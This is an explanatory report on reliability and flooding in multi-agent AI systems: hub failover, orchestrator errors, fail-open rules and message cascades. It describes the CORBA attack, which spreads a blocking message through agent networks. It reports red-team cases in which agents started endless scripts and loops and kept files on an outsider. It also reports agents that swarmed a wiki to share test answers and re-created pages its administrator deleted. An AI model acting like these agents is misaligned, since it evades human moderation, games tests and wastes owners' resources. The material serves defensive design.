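The centralised teams beat the independent ones on five of the six tasks, but teams whose agents never communicate are easy to beat. Decentralised teams, in which the agents debated without an orchestrator, did better than centralised teams on web browsing, office tasks and planning, and worse on finance and software repair. The evidence for central coordination is therefore strongest when the alternative is no communication. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did about as well as one agent working alone.

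In the same paper, Kim and colleagues report an error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, from the agents' logs, of how much extra computing work came from failures of coordination, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. In the researchers' statistical model, amplification had no significant relation to success once they allowed for other factors (p = 0.658).

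*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets these figures beside a theorem about how a checking hub contains errors. Suppose *n* workers each do one part of a job, each makes an error with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. One uncorrected error ruins the whole. Without a check, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a hub catches and corrects a share *d* of the errors, it falls to

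1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

Suppose each agent in the team of twenty does one part of the job and has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. The job fails 18.2% of the time without a check. A hub that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to 4.9%.

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but the amplification figures cannot test it. In the theorem, amplification is the team's chance of failure divided by a single agent's, and that ratio cannot exceed the number of agents in the team. Kim and colleagues' teams had at most four agents, so their figure of 17.2 must measure something else.

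### A faulty centre

The formula also leaves out the hub's own mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that the hub ruins the job itself, for example by dividing it wrongly. The chance of failure is then

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

With the same numbers as before, the team of twenty does as follows:

| Chance that the hub ruins the job | Job fails with the hub |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 9.6% |
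| 14% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 23.9% |

At the break-even point of 14%, the team does no better than it would without a check. If the hub ruins one job in five, the team fails at least 20% of the time, even when the hub catches every error the workers make. The comparison is slightly unfair to hubs because it assumes that, without one, somebody has already divided the job correctly.

A hub can contain its workers' errors and still be vulnerable to its own. A worker's mistake affects one part of the job and goes through a check before it reaches the answer, whereas a mistake by the hub affects every part and, in most designs, goes unchecked. This can happen even when each worker does exactly what the hub asked.

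In one of Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up the recipe for a diorite wall, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. The centralised team gave the same job to three agents: one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting. Only the third agent was necessary. A team can therefore waste its budget on coordination even when no worker makes an error.

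In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, an orchestrator's ability to detect workers' errors and recover from them did not reliably predict how many tasks its team completed. GPT-5 scored 92.7 out of 100 for this ability and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.7, but the team completed 11.7% of its tasks under GPT-5 and 44.1% under Gemini. Kimi K2 scored higher than either, at 95.2, and its team completed 10.1%. Someone who chose an orchestrator for its ability to catch mistakes could end up with one of the lowest completion rates in the test.

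The two kinds of error are not fully separate, because correcting workers takes up the orchestrator's attention. The same paper measures how undecided an orchestrator is about which worker to call next. If it would choose worker *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

This is zero when the choice is certain and 2.8 when all seven workers are equally likely. The researchers fitted a curve to how the entropy changes over time *t*:

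*H*(*t*) = *A*e^(−*γt*) sin(*ωt* + *φ*) + *β* ln(*t* + 1) + *H*₀

The first term describes swings between options, which shrink as the task becomes clearer. The logarithm describes a slow rise in uncertainty as reports pile up in the context window, and *H*₀ is a constant level of uncertainty.

When the researchers replaced the workers' reports with correct ones, the size of the swings, *A*, fell from 3.16 to 0.49. When they added misleading signals, it rose to 9.85. (*A* is a fitted constant, so it can be larger than the entropy ever gets.) The curve has six adjustable constants and the main fits cover only six steps, so a close fit is weak support for the theory behind it. The finding that unreliable workers make the orchestrator less sure of its next decision is more believable than the formula. A hub that absorbs its workers' errors may therefore be closer to making an error itself.

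A second agent could check the hub's decisions, but it would need to get the original request or the workers' evidence by a route the hub does not control. If it saw only the hub's summary of the task and account of the results, it would have the same wrong information as the other agents. The OrchestraBench test with and without a trusted value suggests that permission to correct errors achieves little by itself.

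## Can a hub be duplicated or removed?

Builders can run several copies of a broker, using methods that databases have relied on for decades. An orchestrator is harder to copy because much of its state is text in a language model's context window. Builders can also do without a central hub, but other components must then do its jobs, and some of those jobs, such as stopping every agent at once, become much harder.

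### How a standby takes over

Failover means moving a failed component's work to a standby. The standby needs the messages that the failed hub had already accepted, so the hub has to copy them before it fails. A common design runs three copies of the hub, one of which leads. When an agent sends a message, the leader writes it to a log on disk and sends the entry to the other two copies. It confirms receipt to the agent only when a majority, two of the three, have the entry. If the leader then crashes, at least one surviving copy has every message that the hub confirmed. AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* places a single hub that keeps its state in memory at the lowest of five maturity levels.

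The surviving copies then have to detect the crash. They cannot tell a dead machine from a slow network, so detection is always a guess based on time. In PANDA, the decentralised system built by Laws and Nita-Rotaru, each agent regularly sends another a short "ping". If no reply comes, it asks several other agents to try, and declares the silent agent dead only if they all fail and a timeout passes. With a ping every *T* seconds and no lost messages, the expected detection time is

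*T* × e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58*T*

With a ping every ten seconds, a crash therefore takes about 16 seconds to detect, during which the team of twenty sends about five messages. More frequent pings shorten the wait but add traffic. Waiting for a task to time out is much slower. Internet of Agents, one of the systems PANDA's developers tested for comparison, detected crashes only through timeouts and took 101 seconds on average to fail, while Magentic-One took 8.

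The surviving copies then elect one new leader. Each copy has one vote, and a candidate needs a majority of all three copies, counting the dead one. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, tested this with a hub that holds shared documents for language-model agents and uses Raft, a standard algorithm for copying a log and electing a leader. In each of 30 trials, one agent read a document, Khan killed the leader, and a second agent changed the document through the new leader. The first agent then tried to save work based on the old version. The new leader rejected the save every time, so the record of the earlier read had survived the crash.

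The elections took a median of about two seconds. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of around 10%. The design also has a known gap, because the hub answers a read before the other copies have recorded it, and a crash in the next 5 milliseconds or so can lose the record of that read.

Finally, the new leader replays the log and resends every message that no recipient has acknowledged. Some of those recipients had already done the work, and only the acknowledgement was lost. To stop them doing it twice, each message carries a unique identifier. The program that runs the recipient records the identifier of each message it handles and ignores duplicates.

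### Two leaders at once

If the old leader is still running, failover can leave two hubs acting as leader, which engineers call split brain. Suppose a network fault separates a team's two hubs, leaving ten agents on each side. Neither hub gets a reply from the other, so both act as leader. Both assign the same task, and their logs diverge.

A hub needs at least three copies to choose a leader safely by vote. With only two, a rule that lets one copy lead alone will produce two leaders when the network between them is cut, and a rule that requires both copies will stop the system when either is lost. With three, the rule can require two copies to agree on a leader, and only one side of a cut can contain two.

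After a majority vote chooses a new leader, agents still have to reject orders that the old leader has already sent or keeps sending until it detects its replacement. In one method, each new leader gets a higher number than the last and includes it in every order. Agents ignore any order with a lower number than the highest they have received. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) has a similar safeguard, though it covers infrastructure for training AI models, not a message hub. Once a new coordinator has prepared its update, the receiving programs ignore anything the old one still sends.

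PANDA numbers its tasks for the same reason. An agent in a chain may pass on its work but crash before confirming this. The agent before it then reissues the task, and two versions of the same work travel down the chain. The reissued version has the higher number, so agents that have received it drop the older one.

### What a second hub is worth

If two hubs are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year, compared with 8.8 hours for one hub. The three-copy design needs two working copies, so it would be down for about 95 seconds a year.

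The calculation changes greatly with common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent components together. Let *u* be the share of time that each hub is down, and *β* the share of its failures that strike both hubs. If shared failures last as long as the others, both hubs are down for

*βu* + ((1 − *β*)*u*)²

of the time. With *u* = 0.001, this gives:

| Share of failures that strike both hubs | Yearly time with both hubs down |
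|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 5.8 minutes |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 4.4 hours |
| All | 8.8 hours |

In the 10% case, coincidences account for less than half a minute of the 53 minutes. A third hub with the same shared causes would save almost nothing, whereas halving the shared causes would save 26 minutes. These causes include a common power supply, a bad configuration file that reaches every copy, and a bug in the software they all run. The log can also be a shared cause, because replaying a malformed message that crashed the leader can crash the standby too.

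The table also leaves out the time that failover takes. If a hub's 8.8 hours of downtime consist of 526 one-minute outages and each election takes two seconds, switching alone adds up to over 17 minutes a year, compared with 32 seconds of downtime in the ideal case.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Redundant software contributed to an outage in the Northern Virginia region (us-east-1) of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. This was not an agent system, but a duplicated hub could have the same fault. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the trouble began with DynamoDB's records in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. Many other services depend on DynamoDB, which is a database service.

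One program drew up plans for the records, and three copies of another, the "DNS Enactor", applied them. The copies ran independently in three zones so that updates would continue if one failed. On the night of 19 October, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in force. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the clean-up deleted the old plan because it was so out of date.

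The region's DynamoDB address was now empty, and the inconsistent state stopped all the Enactors from making further updates. Engineers took 2 hours and 37 minutes to restore the records by hand. Related problems continued until the following afternoon.

Running only one Enactor would have prevented the race between copies, but it would have created a single point of failure. The copies ran in separate zones but followed the same flawed procedure. Comparing versions at the moment of each write, as agents do when they check a leader's number on every order, would have kept the old plan from being applied.

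Automatic failover caused more trouble later that morning. Health checks began to fail on working machines because their network settings had not yet arrived, so the system took healthy capacity out of service. The connection errors ended after engineers switched automatic failover off. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer (a component that spreads traffic over several machines) can remove this way. A hub could have a similar limit, such as requiring a person's approval after a set number of failovers in an hour.

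Duplication also helped customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions. They could still use those copies that night, although updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged. The outage is therefore a reason to test redundancy rather than avoid it. In its guidance for agent systems, AWS recommends regular failover exercises and warns that teams otherwise discover the gaps in their fallback plans during real incidents.

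### Why an orchestrator is harder to copy

Two copies of a broker that process the same log in the same order reach the same state, so a standby broker is interchangeable with the original. Two copies of an orchestrator can reach different states even when they process the same log in the same order.

An orchestrator's plan and the reports it is based on sit in its context window. If the orchestrator reads every message in the team of twenty, it takes in 6,000 tokens a minute. After half an hour, a standby with only the message log would have to read 180,000 tokens to catch up, and it might still reach a different plan. Laws and Nita-Rotaru propose saving the plan, the finished subtasks with their results, and the list of subtasks in progress to another agent, which watches for a crash and starts a replacement from the latest save. With a save every five minutes, the replacement would have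 at most 30,000 tokens of new messages to read. PANDA's published tests include no separate result for a crashed orchestrator, so it is unclear how well this works.

A faithful copy also preserves mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it. A language model made these judgements and no person checked a sample, so the counts are approximate.

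A restored orchestrator may also repeat an action because it words its request differently the second time. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment, and its model generates a new reference number when it pays again. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number, so Bob gets $1,000. In tests with a simulated bank, all 10 restored runs paid twice, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. Setting the model to pick its most likely word each time does not reliably prevent this, because tiny hardware rounding differences can change the text.

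None of the 12 agent frameworks that Zheng and colleagues surveyed guarantees that an action happens exactly once. The researchers propose using a second model to compare each request made after a restore with a log of earlier actions, but they had not built it. Ordinary software can do part of this job. The host saves the exact request, including its identifier, before sending it, and after a crash it resends the saved text instead of asking the model for a new request.

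Two copies of an orchestrator are also likely to fail together. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed Magentic-One runs and found that in 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which ended the run. A standby that sent the same conversation to the same provider would probably have been rejected too.

Running several orchestrators and taking a vote has a similar weakness. The classical result is that *N* copies can tolerate *f* arbitrarily faulty ones if *N* ≥ 3*f* + 1, so four copies tolerate one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that this rule assumes the copies fail independently, and that models from one family can make the same error at the same time. If two of the four do so, the guarantee no longer holds. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites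 evidence that models from different companies pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, so using different providers helps less than it seems to.

A practical compromise is to replicate the broker and run one orchestrator at a time. The broker's log records every decision the orchestrator makes, so a replacement orchestrator can start from those decisions without reproducing the reasoning.

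### Smaller hubs, relays and gossip

Splitting a hub limits how many agents one failure affects. If four hubs serve five agents each, a crash cuts off five agents instead of twenty. Each agent still loses its hub for 8.8 hours a year, so the total loss stays at 175 agent-hours. A job that needs all four groups loses more time than before, because at least one of four independent hubs is down for 35 hours a year. Splitting therefore suits work that divides into separate parts. Messages between groups also cross two hubs.

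Another option is to keep one hub but give it less to do. At the higher maturity levels in AWS's guidance, an arbiter steps in only when agents conflict, instead of handling every message. Agents can then keep exchanging messages while the arbiter is down. AWS also warns that agents with no arbiter at all can deadlock, each waiting for another, when they compete for the same resource. This is vendor advice, not an experimental result.

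Relay servers work like email servers, with each organisation running one for its own agents. Qiu, Miao and colleagues built a system, described in *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026), in which the sender's server signs a message and passes it to the recipient's server. The sender's server keeps a copy and retries until the recipient's server confirms that it has saved the message. The recipient can therefore be offline when the message arrives, and either it or a new instance that replaces it can read the message later.

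The prototype completed its travel-booking workflow in all 10 runs of the variants in which agents went offline or were replaced by new instances. In tests on a single machine, it added about 2.7 milliseconds per message compared with a direct connection. No central company has to carry all the traffic, but each server is still a hub for its own organisation, and the server's operator can read the stored messages. A message can be delivered only when both servers are running. If each is available 99.9% of the time, at least one is down for 17.5 hours a year, although short outages delay messages rather than lose them. The servers also find each other through DNS, so a bad address record could cut off a relay, as happened with DynamoDB.

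Gossip removes the central component. Each agent regularly passes its news to a few others, which pass it on. If every informed agent tells two others in each round, the number of informed agents can at most triple each round, so the news could reach all 20 agents in three rounds. In practice it takes longer because agents sometimes pick a recipient that already has the news. A crashed agent has little effect because the news can take another path.

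When agents share information by gossip instead of through a hub, they hold different versions of the facts for a while, so two of them may claim the same task. Habiba and Khan (2025), in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, list stale information, weak agreement on actions and the spread of false data among the limits of gossip. Their paper proposes a research agenda and does not test a system. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) designs experiments for a simulated network but explicitly makes no claim of "definitive empirical superiority".

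PANDA, which has been tested, uses gossip only to spread word of which agents exist and what they can do. Agents on the same task communicate over direct, reliable connections. One of its three team layouts keeps an orchestrator, and that layout produced the best answers when agents crashed. It scored 68.1 out of 100 when each agent could search only half of the source material, compared with 60.4 for a chain and 57.1 for a fully connected team. PANDA replaces crashed agents in all three layouts, which explains its resilience better than the lack of a centre does.

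Moving away from one hub also means giving up a central log and a common stop:

| Arrangement | Record of messages | Stopping every agent |
|---|---|---|
| One hub with standbys | One log, in several copies | One order to the leader |
| Four smaller hubs | Four logs to combine | An order to each hub |
| Relays between organisations | Each organisation holds its own | Every organisation has to act |
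| Gossip | Fragments held by the agents | The order has to spread to every agent |

This is mostly extra work when one owner runs all four hubs, but when the hubs belong to different organisations, it depends on who has the authority to act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an organisation can act on the whole of a system it governs alone, but not on the whole of an environment it shares with other organisations. Open networks may have no central authority. If an order to stop spreads by gossip, a faulty or compromised agent may also not pass it on.

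### What to do while the hub is down

Standbys and alternatives reduce outages but don't eliminate them, so a builder still has to decide whether agents that can't reach the hub's checks should carry on (fail open) or stop (fail closed).

The choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the check would refuse a share *r* of actions, a bad action that gets through costs *H*, and holding up a good one costs *C*. Failing open does less damage when

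*rH* < (1 − *r*)*C*

In a ten-minute outage, the team of twenty sends 200 messages. If 1% of them are bad, failing open lets 2 bad messages through, while failing closed delays 198 good ones. Failing closed is better only if a bad message does more than 99 times as much damage as delaying a good one. A bad payment or deletion easily does that much damage, but a bad status update rarely does, so one system can sensibly use both rules. The estimate of *r* is reliable only for accidental outages, because an attacker who can disable the check will do so just before sending something harmful. This is a reason to make security checks fail closed even when bad messages are rare.

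The rule also has to cover a check that returns wrong results. Amazon designed its customer support site to fail open, meaning it would bypass an account-data system that failed to respond properly. During the October outage the system did respond, but with invalid data, and the site locked legitimate customers out for almost three hours.

A careless default can be worse than either rule. In 25 of the 26 Magentic-One runs that ended at the content filter, the test program printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Readers could have mistaken it for the agents' answer, so an error message would have been more useful.

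Between the two rules lies a reduced mode, in which agents finish only safe local work. Amazon's servers did something like this during the outage. Each physical server needs a "lease", a permission that a management system renews every few minutes. When the leases expired, customers' programs on those servers kept running, but the servers could not take new ones. (Renewing all the leases at once later overloaded the management system.)

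For a team of agents, the host could hold a similar permission from the hub. Once the permission lapsed, an agent could still read its own files, run tests and write drafts, but the host would block payments, outgoing email, deletions and claims on new tasks. The host should enforce these limits because the agent's model might misjudge what is safe or follow a malicious instruction.

Local work becomes less safe the longer the outage lasts, because agents act on facts that others have since changed. Khan's hub can refuse work based on an outdated document only if it has a record that the agent read that document. In Khan's main test, the hub observed 26.1% of the references that agents drew on in a single step, and less than 70% of the genuine ones over a whole session. The check would therefore miss some outdated work.

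A time limit on the reduced mode keeps this problem small and also limits the backlog. If every agent in the team of twenty queues one message a minute for the whole team, each has 190 messages waiting after ten minutes. Those messages total 57,000 tokens, more than a quarter of an agent's context window.

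## How can one agent flood a shared channel, and has it happened?

A backlog after an outage can overwhelm agents with messages, and so can a single agent that posts too much while the hub is working normally. Flooding means sending so much, deliberately or accidentally, that a channel, its readers or its hub can no longer function. In the team of twenty, the readers are overwhelmed well before the hub is. Floods have also happened outside the laboratory, although in the largest ones many agents each posted a little.

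### The cost of reading

The team's total reading, in tokens a minute, is

reading = messages per minute × tokens per message × recipients

In normal operation, the team of twenty reads 20 × 300 × 19 = 114,000 tokens a minute. If one agent starts posting 60 messages a minute while the other nineteen carry on as before, the channel carries 79 messages a minute. Total reading rises to 79 × 300 × 19 = 450,300 tokens a minute, almost four times as much.

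Each of the other agents receives 60 messages a minute from the flooder and 18 from the rest of the team. At 300 tokens per message, that is 23,400 tokens a minute, which fills a context window of 200,000 tokens in about 8.5 minutes instead of 35. More than three quarters of the text comes from the flooder. The flooder doesn't receive its own messages, so it still reads 5,700 tokens a minute and gets no sign of the problem unless another agent complains.

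Sixty messages a minute is 300 tokens a second, which is faster than many language models write. But a script can resend the same text without running the model again, and a tool can paste a long file into a single message. The formula multiplies three quantities, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. The table compares normal operation with three floods by one agent.

| What one agent sends each minute | Messages reaching the hub | Team's total reading (tokens) | Reading by the worst-affected agent (tokens) |
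|---|---|---|---|
| 1 normal message to everyone | 20 | 114,000 | 5,700 |
| 60 normal messages to everyone | 79 | 450,300 | 23,400 |
| 1 message of 18,000 tokens to everyone | 20 | 450,300 | 23,400 |
| 60 normal messages to one agent | 79 | 126,300 | 23,400 |

A monitor that counts messages would miss the single long message. One that tracks how much the whole team reads would probably miss the flood aimed at one agent, because the total rises by only 11% even though that agent's context window fills in 8.5 minutes.

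The host determines what happens when the window is full. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects language models to chat services, email and other tools, prompts an agent to save important information and then compresses the older text. An agent in the team of twenty would reach that point once or twice an hour in normal operation and about seven times an hour during the flood. If each compression had a 5% chance of losing a particular fact, the chance of losing it over seven compressions would be about 30%. An agent can therefore keep working throughout a flood while gradually forgetting what it was asked to do.

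### Why the hub suffers later

A simple formula for queues gives the average time a message spends at the hub:

mean delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The hub in the example can process 100 messages a minute. With 20 arriving each minute, the mean delay is 1/80 of a minute, or 0.75 seconds. With 79 arriving, it is 1/21 of a minute, or 2.9 seconds. The difference would hardly matter to an agent that takes several seconds over each step.

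The formula makes several assumptions:

- Messages arrive at random times, independently of one another.
- Processing times vary at random around an average, here 0.6 seconds, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- The hub processes one message at a time, in order of arrival, and its queue has unlimited space.
- Arrivals stay below capacity, at a steady rate, for long enough that the queue settles down.

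Real floods break some of these assumptions. A script that sends its 60 messages in a burst at the start of each minute causes longer queues than one that sends them at random times. The formula also ignores outgoing copies, which rise from 380 to 1,501 a minute during the flood. A hub that could send only 1,000 a minute would fall behind.

The delay rises steeply as arrivals approach capacity. If the flooder posts 80 messages a minute, 99 arrive in total and the mean delay is one minute. If it posts 81, arrivals equal capacity and the formula gives no finite answer. If it posts 100, the hub receives 19 more messages a minute than it can process, and the backlog grows until the flood stops or the hub runs out of memory.

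The agents reading the channel have queues too, and usually less capacity than the hub. Suppose the host runs an agent's model once for each incoming message, and each run takes three seconds. The agent can then handle 20 messages a minute, which is just enough for its usual 19. During the flood it receives 78, so its backlog grows by 58 a minute. After ten minutes, 580 messages are waiting, and a new one has to wait 29 minutes, even if it is a request to stop. The hub delivered that message in about three seconds, so the hub's statistics look normal.

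A host can avoid this wait by giving the model all the waiting messages at once, but then they enter the context window together. An orchestrator that reads every message before passing it on has the same problem as any other reader. The flood raises its intake from 6,000 to 23,700 tokens a minute, so its window fills in about 8.4 minutes instead of 33.

### Replies to replies

A flood doesn't need a flooder. On a shared channel, every message reaches nineteen agents that might answer it, and each answer reaches nineteen agents again. If each reader replies with probability *p*, a message causes on average

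*R* = 19*p*

replies. When *R* is below 1, the replies die out, and one original post leads to 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) messages on average, including the post itself. When *R* is above 1, each round of replies is on average larger than the last, and the traffic can grow without an attacker. The threshold is *p* = 1/19, or about 5.3%.

The next table assumes that the team's usual 20 messages a minute are all original posts and that replies come on top.

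| Chance that a reader replies | Replies per message | Messages per original post | Total messages a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 2% | 0.38 | 1.6 | 32 |
| 4% | 0.76 | 4.2 | 83 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 20 | 400 |
| 10% | 1.9 | No limit | Grows until something fails |

This hub would overload before the team reached the threshold. The team would hit the hub's limit of 100 messages a minute at a reply probability of about 4.2%, when every thread still dies out eventually.

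Above the threshold, replies multiply quickly. If readers reply 10% of the time, a single post leads on average to 170 replies in the eighth round alone. About one post in five still dies out by chance because its early replies get no answers, so a short test could end quietly and mislead the builder.

The threshold also falls as the team grows. In a team of *n* agents it is 1/(*n* − 1), which is 25% for five agents and about 1% for a hundred. Agents that reply to 10% of messages don't flood a team of five, where each post leads to 1.7 messages on average. At the same reply rate, a team of twenty can flood itself, so a small pilot is a poor test of a larger system.

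The model is crude because it assumes every reader is equally likely to reply to every message. A question to the whole channel may get nineteen answers, while a routine status update may get none. Agents may also reply less as a topic runs out. The useful measure is the average number of replies per message, which a builder can calculate from the channel's log without knowing why the agents replied.

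Asking agents to stop replying may not help much. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but responded again whenever somebody new addressed it. It had no mute function, so it could not filter incoming messages or stop the host from running its model on them. In a team, the program that carries the messages would have to provide the mute function.

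Another agent, Flux, mistook its own posts for messages from a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare the two. The confusion lasted about six minutes before Flux ended the conversation. If a channel returns an agent's posts to it without marking them clearly, every message can draw one more reply, from the agent that sent it.

### Storage, money and attention

Attachments fill a disk much sooner than text messages do. At about 1,300 bytes each, the 79 messages a minute in the example add up to roughly 150 MB a day, or nearly 3 GB if the hub stores a separate copy for every recipient. In one *Agents of Chaos* test, a researcher sent more than ten emails in a row, each with a file of about 10 MB, until an agent's owner confirmed that the email server was out of service. Ten such emails take up about as much space as 16 hours of the example's text messages.

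In the second part of that test, the same researcher, who did not own the agents, asked two of them to remember all their conversations with her. Each kept a file about her that grew with every exchange, and the owner got no notice of this. Shapira and colleagues stopped there, so they showed that an outsider could make the files grow but not that the files would have filled the disk. The email result is also hard to generalise, because 100 MB is a small amount for a mail server and they don't explain which limit the emails hit.

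A flood also costs money. Providers of language models generally charge by the token, and the host usually sends the whole context window to the model at every step, so a team pays for the same message many times. If an agent receives *r* new tokens a minute and its model runs once a minute, then after *k* minutes the model has processed

*r* × *k*(*k* + 1)/2

tokens. In the first eight minutes of the flood, each reader receives 187,200 tokens, but its model processes 842,400, compared with 205,200 in normal operation. At an invented price of $2 per million tokens, the nineteen readers cost $32 for those eight minutes instead of about $8. Some providers charge less for text that a model has just processed, which would reduce both bills. If all the agents draw on one prepaid account, the flood can stop the whole team by emptying it.

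Human attention runs out sooner than any of these. A person needs about a minute to read a message of 300 tokens, so nobody could read this channel in full even before the flood. A supervisor might instead read one message a minute, picked at random. In a normal hour, about 57 of those 60 messages would come from the other nineteen agents, but during the flood only about 14 would. One noisy agent can therefore hide much of what the rest of the team is doing without altering or deleting their messages.

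### A message that spreads

Researchers have also flooded teams on purpose. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *When Messages Go Wrong*) tested an attack that begins with one message to one agent. The message makes the agent produce useless output. That output goes back to the agent, which keeps it busy, and on to its neighbours, which start doing the same. In terms of the reply formula, the attack is meant to push the chance of a reply towards 100%.

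An agent counted as blocked if, from some point on, it produced only the useless response. The researchers used two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and four models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared five topologies and measured how many agents ended up blocked and how many turns the attack took to peak. The ranges cover the four models.

| Topology | Agents blocked | Turns to reach the peak |
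|---|---|---|
| Star (one agent in the centre) | 92–98% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Cycle | 85–98% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Chain | 78–88% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Random connections | 67–75% | 5.8–6.3 |

The attack peaked fastest in the star with every model. The star also had the largest share of blocked agents with three of the four models. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, with which 98.3% of agents were blocked in the cycle and 96.7% in the star. All the published shares are multiples of one sixtieth, which would fit ten trials with six agents each. If so, the gap is a single agent.

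The attack spreads quickly in a star because the centre is one step away from every other agent, which is also why an orchestrator's error spreads quickly. The centre in these tests was a language model, so it could both follow the instruction and spread it. The result therefore shows a risk for orchestrators in particular. A broker doesn't act on the text it carries, so it can't be blocked in this way, but it would still deliver the message to every address on it.

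The attack was less reliable when the agents shared one chat history and communicated by broadcast. In teams of ten, it blocked from 30% of the agents (GPT-3.5-turbo in AutoGen) to 92% (GPT-4o-mini in Camel), although it reached its peak in fewer than two turns on average. Zhou, Li and colleagues present their method as stronger than an older, simpler attack, and it was stronger in every topology in the table. On the broadcast channel, however, the older attack sometimes did better. For example, with five GPT-3.5-turbo agents in AutoGen, the older attack blocked 74% and the new one blocked 22%.

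These models were already old or small by 2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. In one of the failed attacks there, a malicious instruction was broadcast to the agents, and they identified it as a policy violation. But if newer agents do pass a message on, it will still reach everyone soonest through the centre of a star network, whatever model they run on.

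### The nine-day conversation

Agents that resist a crude attack can still give in to a polite request. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with email, a disk and the ability to run commands, and talked to people and other agents on Discord. Shapira and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who didn't own the agents could get them into an endless loop.

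The first two attempts involved only Ash, one of the agents running on Kimi K2.5. When asked to watch its files until nothing changed, Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped. It was then asked to watch a file that each check would alter, and it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The example's rate of 60 messages a minute is plausible because scripts like these can keep posting long after the model has moved on.

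In a third attempt, the researchers asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, which led to the six minutes in which Flux mistook its own posts for another agent's. Finally, they asked the two agents to keep answering each other. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Ash and Flux designed a coordination protocol, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

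This was a tiny flood. It amounted to 60,000 tokens over nine days, or fewer than five a minute. An agent in the team of twenty reads 60,000 tokens in under 11 minutes on a normal day. With only two agents, each message has one reader. Even if that reader always replies, *R* is exactly 1, so the conversation continues but doesn't grow.

The same instruction would be far more dangerous on a channel with twenty agents. If every agent answered every message, one post would cause 19 replies in the first round, 361 in the second and 6,859 in the third. Each agent would then have about ten context windows' worth of text to read. Builders can take this risk seriously without a published experiment, because only the number of readers has changed.

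The researchers induced this loop deliberately, after an earlier scare in which two agents seemed to be stuck answering each other. Their owner panicked and took one of them down, but it later emerged that a person had been prompting more replies every few messages. A false alarm can therefore lead a team to take down an agent needlessly, and a log that clearly separated people's messages from agents' messages would have helped here. Unplanned loops also occur. Shapira and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges and token-consuming spirals across seven multi-agent frameworks.

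### A wiki with one administrator

The largest documented flood of a public shared channel took place on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki about 25 years old that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. Sydney Von Arx and three other independent researchers published the evidence on collusion.wiki in September 2026. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, nearly all on this wiki. The agents were working on timed web-search questions, many of them identical, and used the wiki to share answers and advice.

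The agents first posted successfully on 24 May 2026. A human moderator noticed them and cleaned up on 2 June, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.

Thirteen thousand edits in a week is only 1.3 a minute, a small fraction of the normal traffic in the team of twenty. The software could easily store that many edits, but the wiki's administrator couldn't keep up with them. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that, by the researchers' estimates, the agents created roughly 400 pages a day for five days while the administrator deleted around 100 a day. At that rate, about 1,500 surplus pages build up in five days. The agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own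 collection of links. Some noticed the deletions and made backup copies, so the clean-up led to more pages.

No single agent had to post much. The roughly 17,000 edits on DSEWiki were made under more than 3,700 names, an average of fewer than five edits per name. Agents chose their own names and one agent may have used several, so the number of agents is uncertain. Either way, a posting limit per name would have had to be very low to make a difference.

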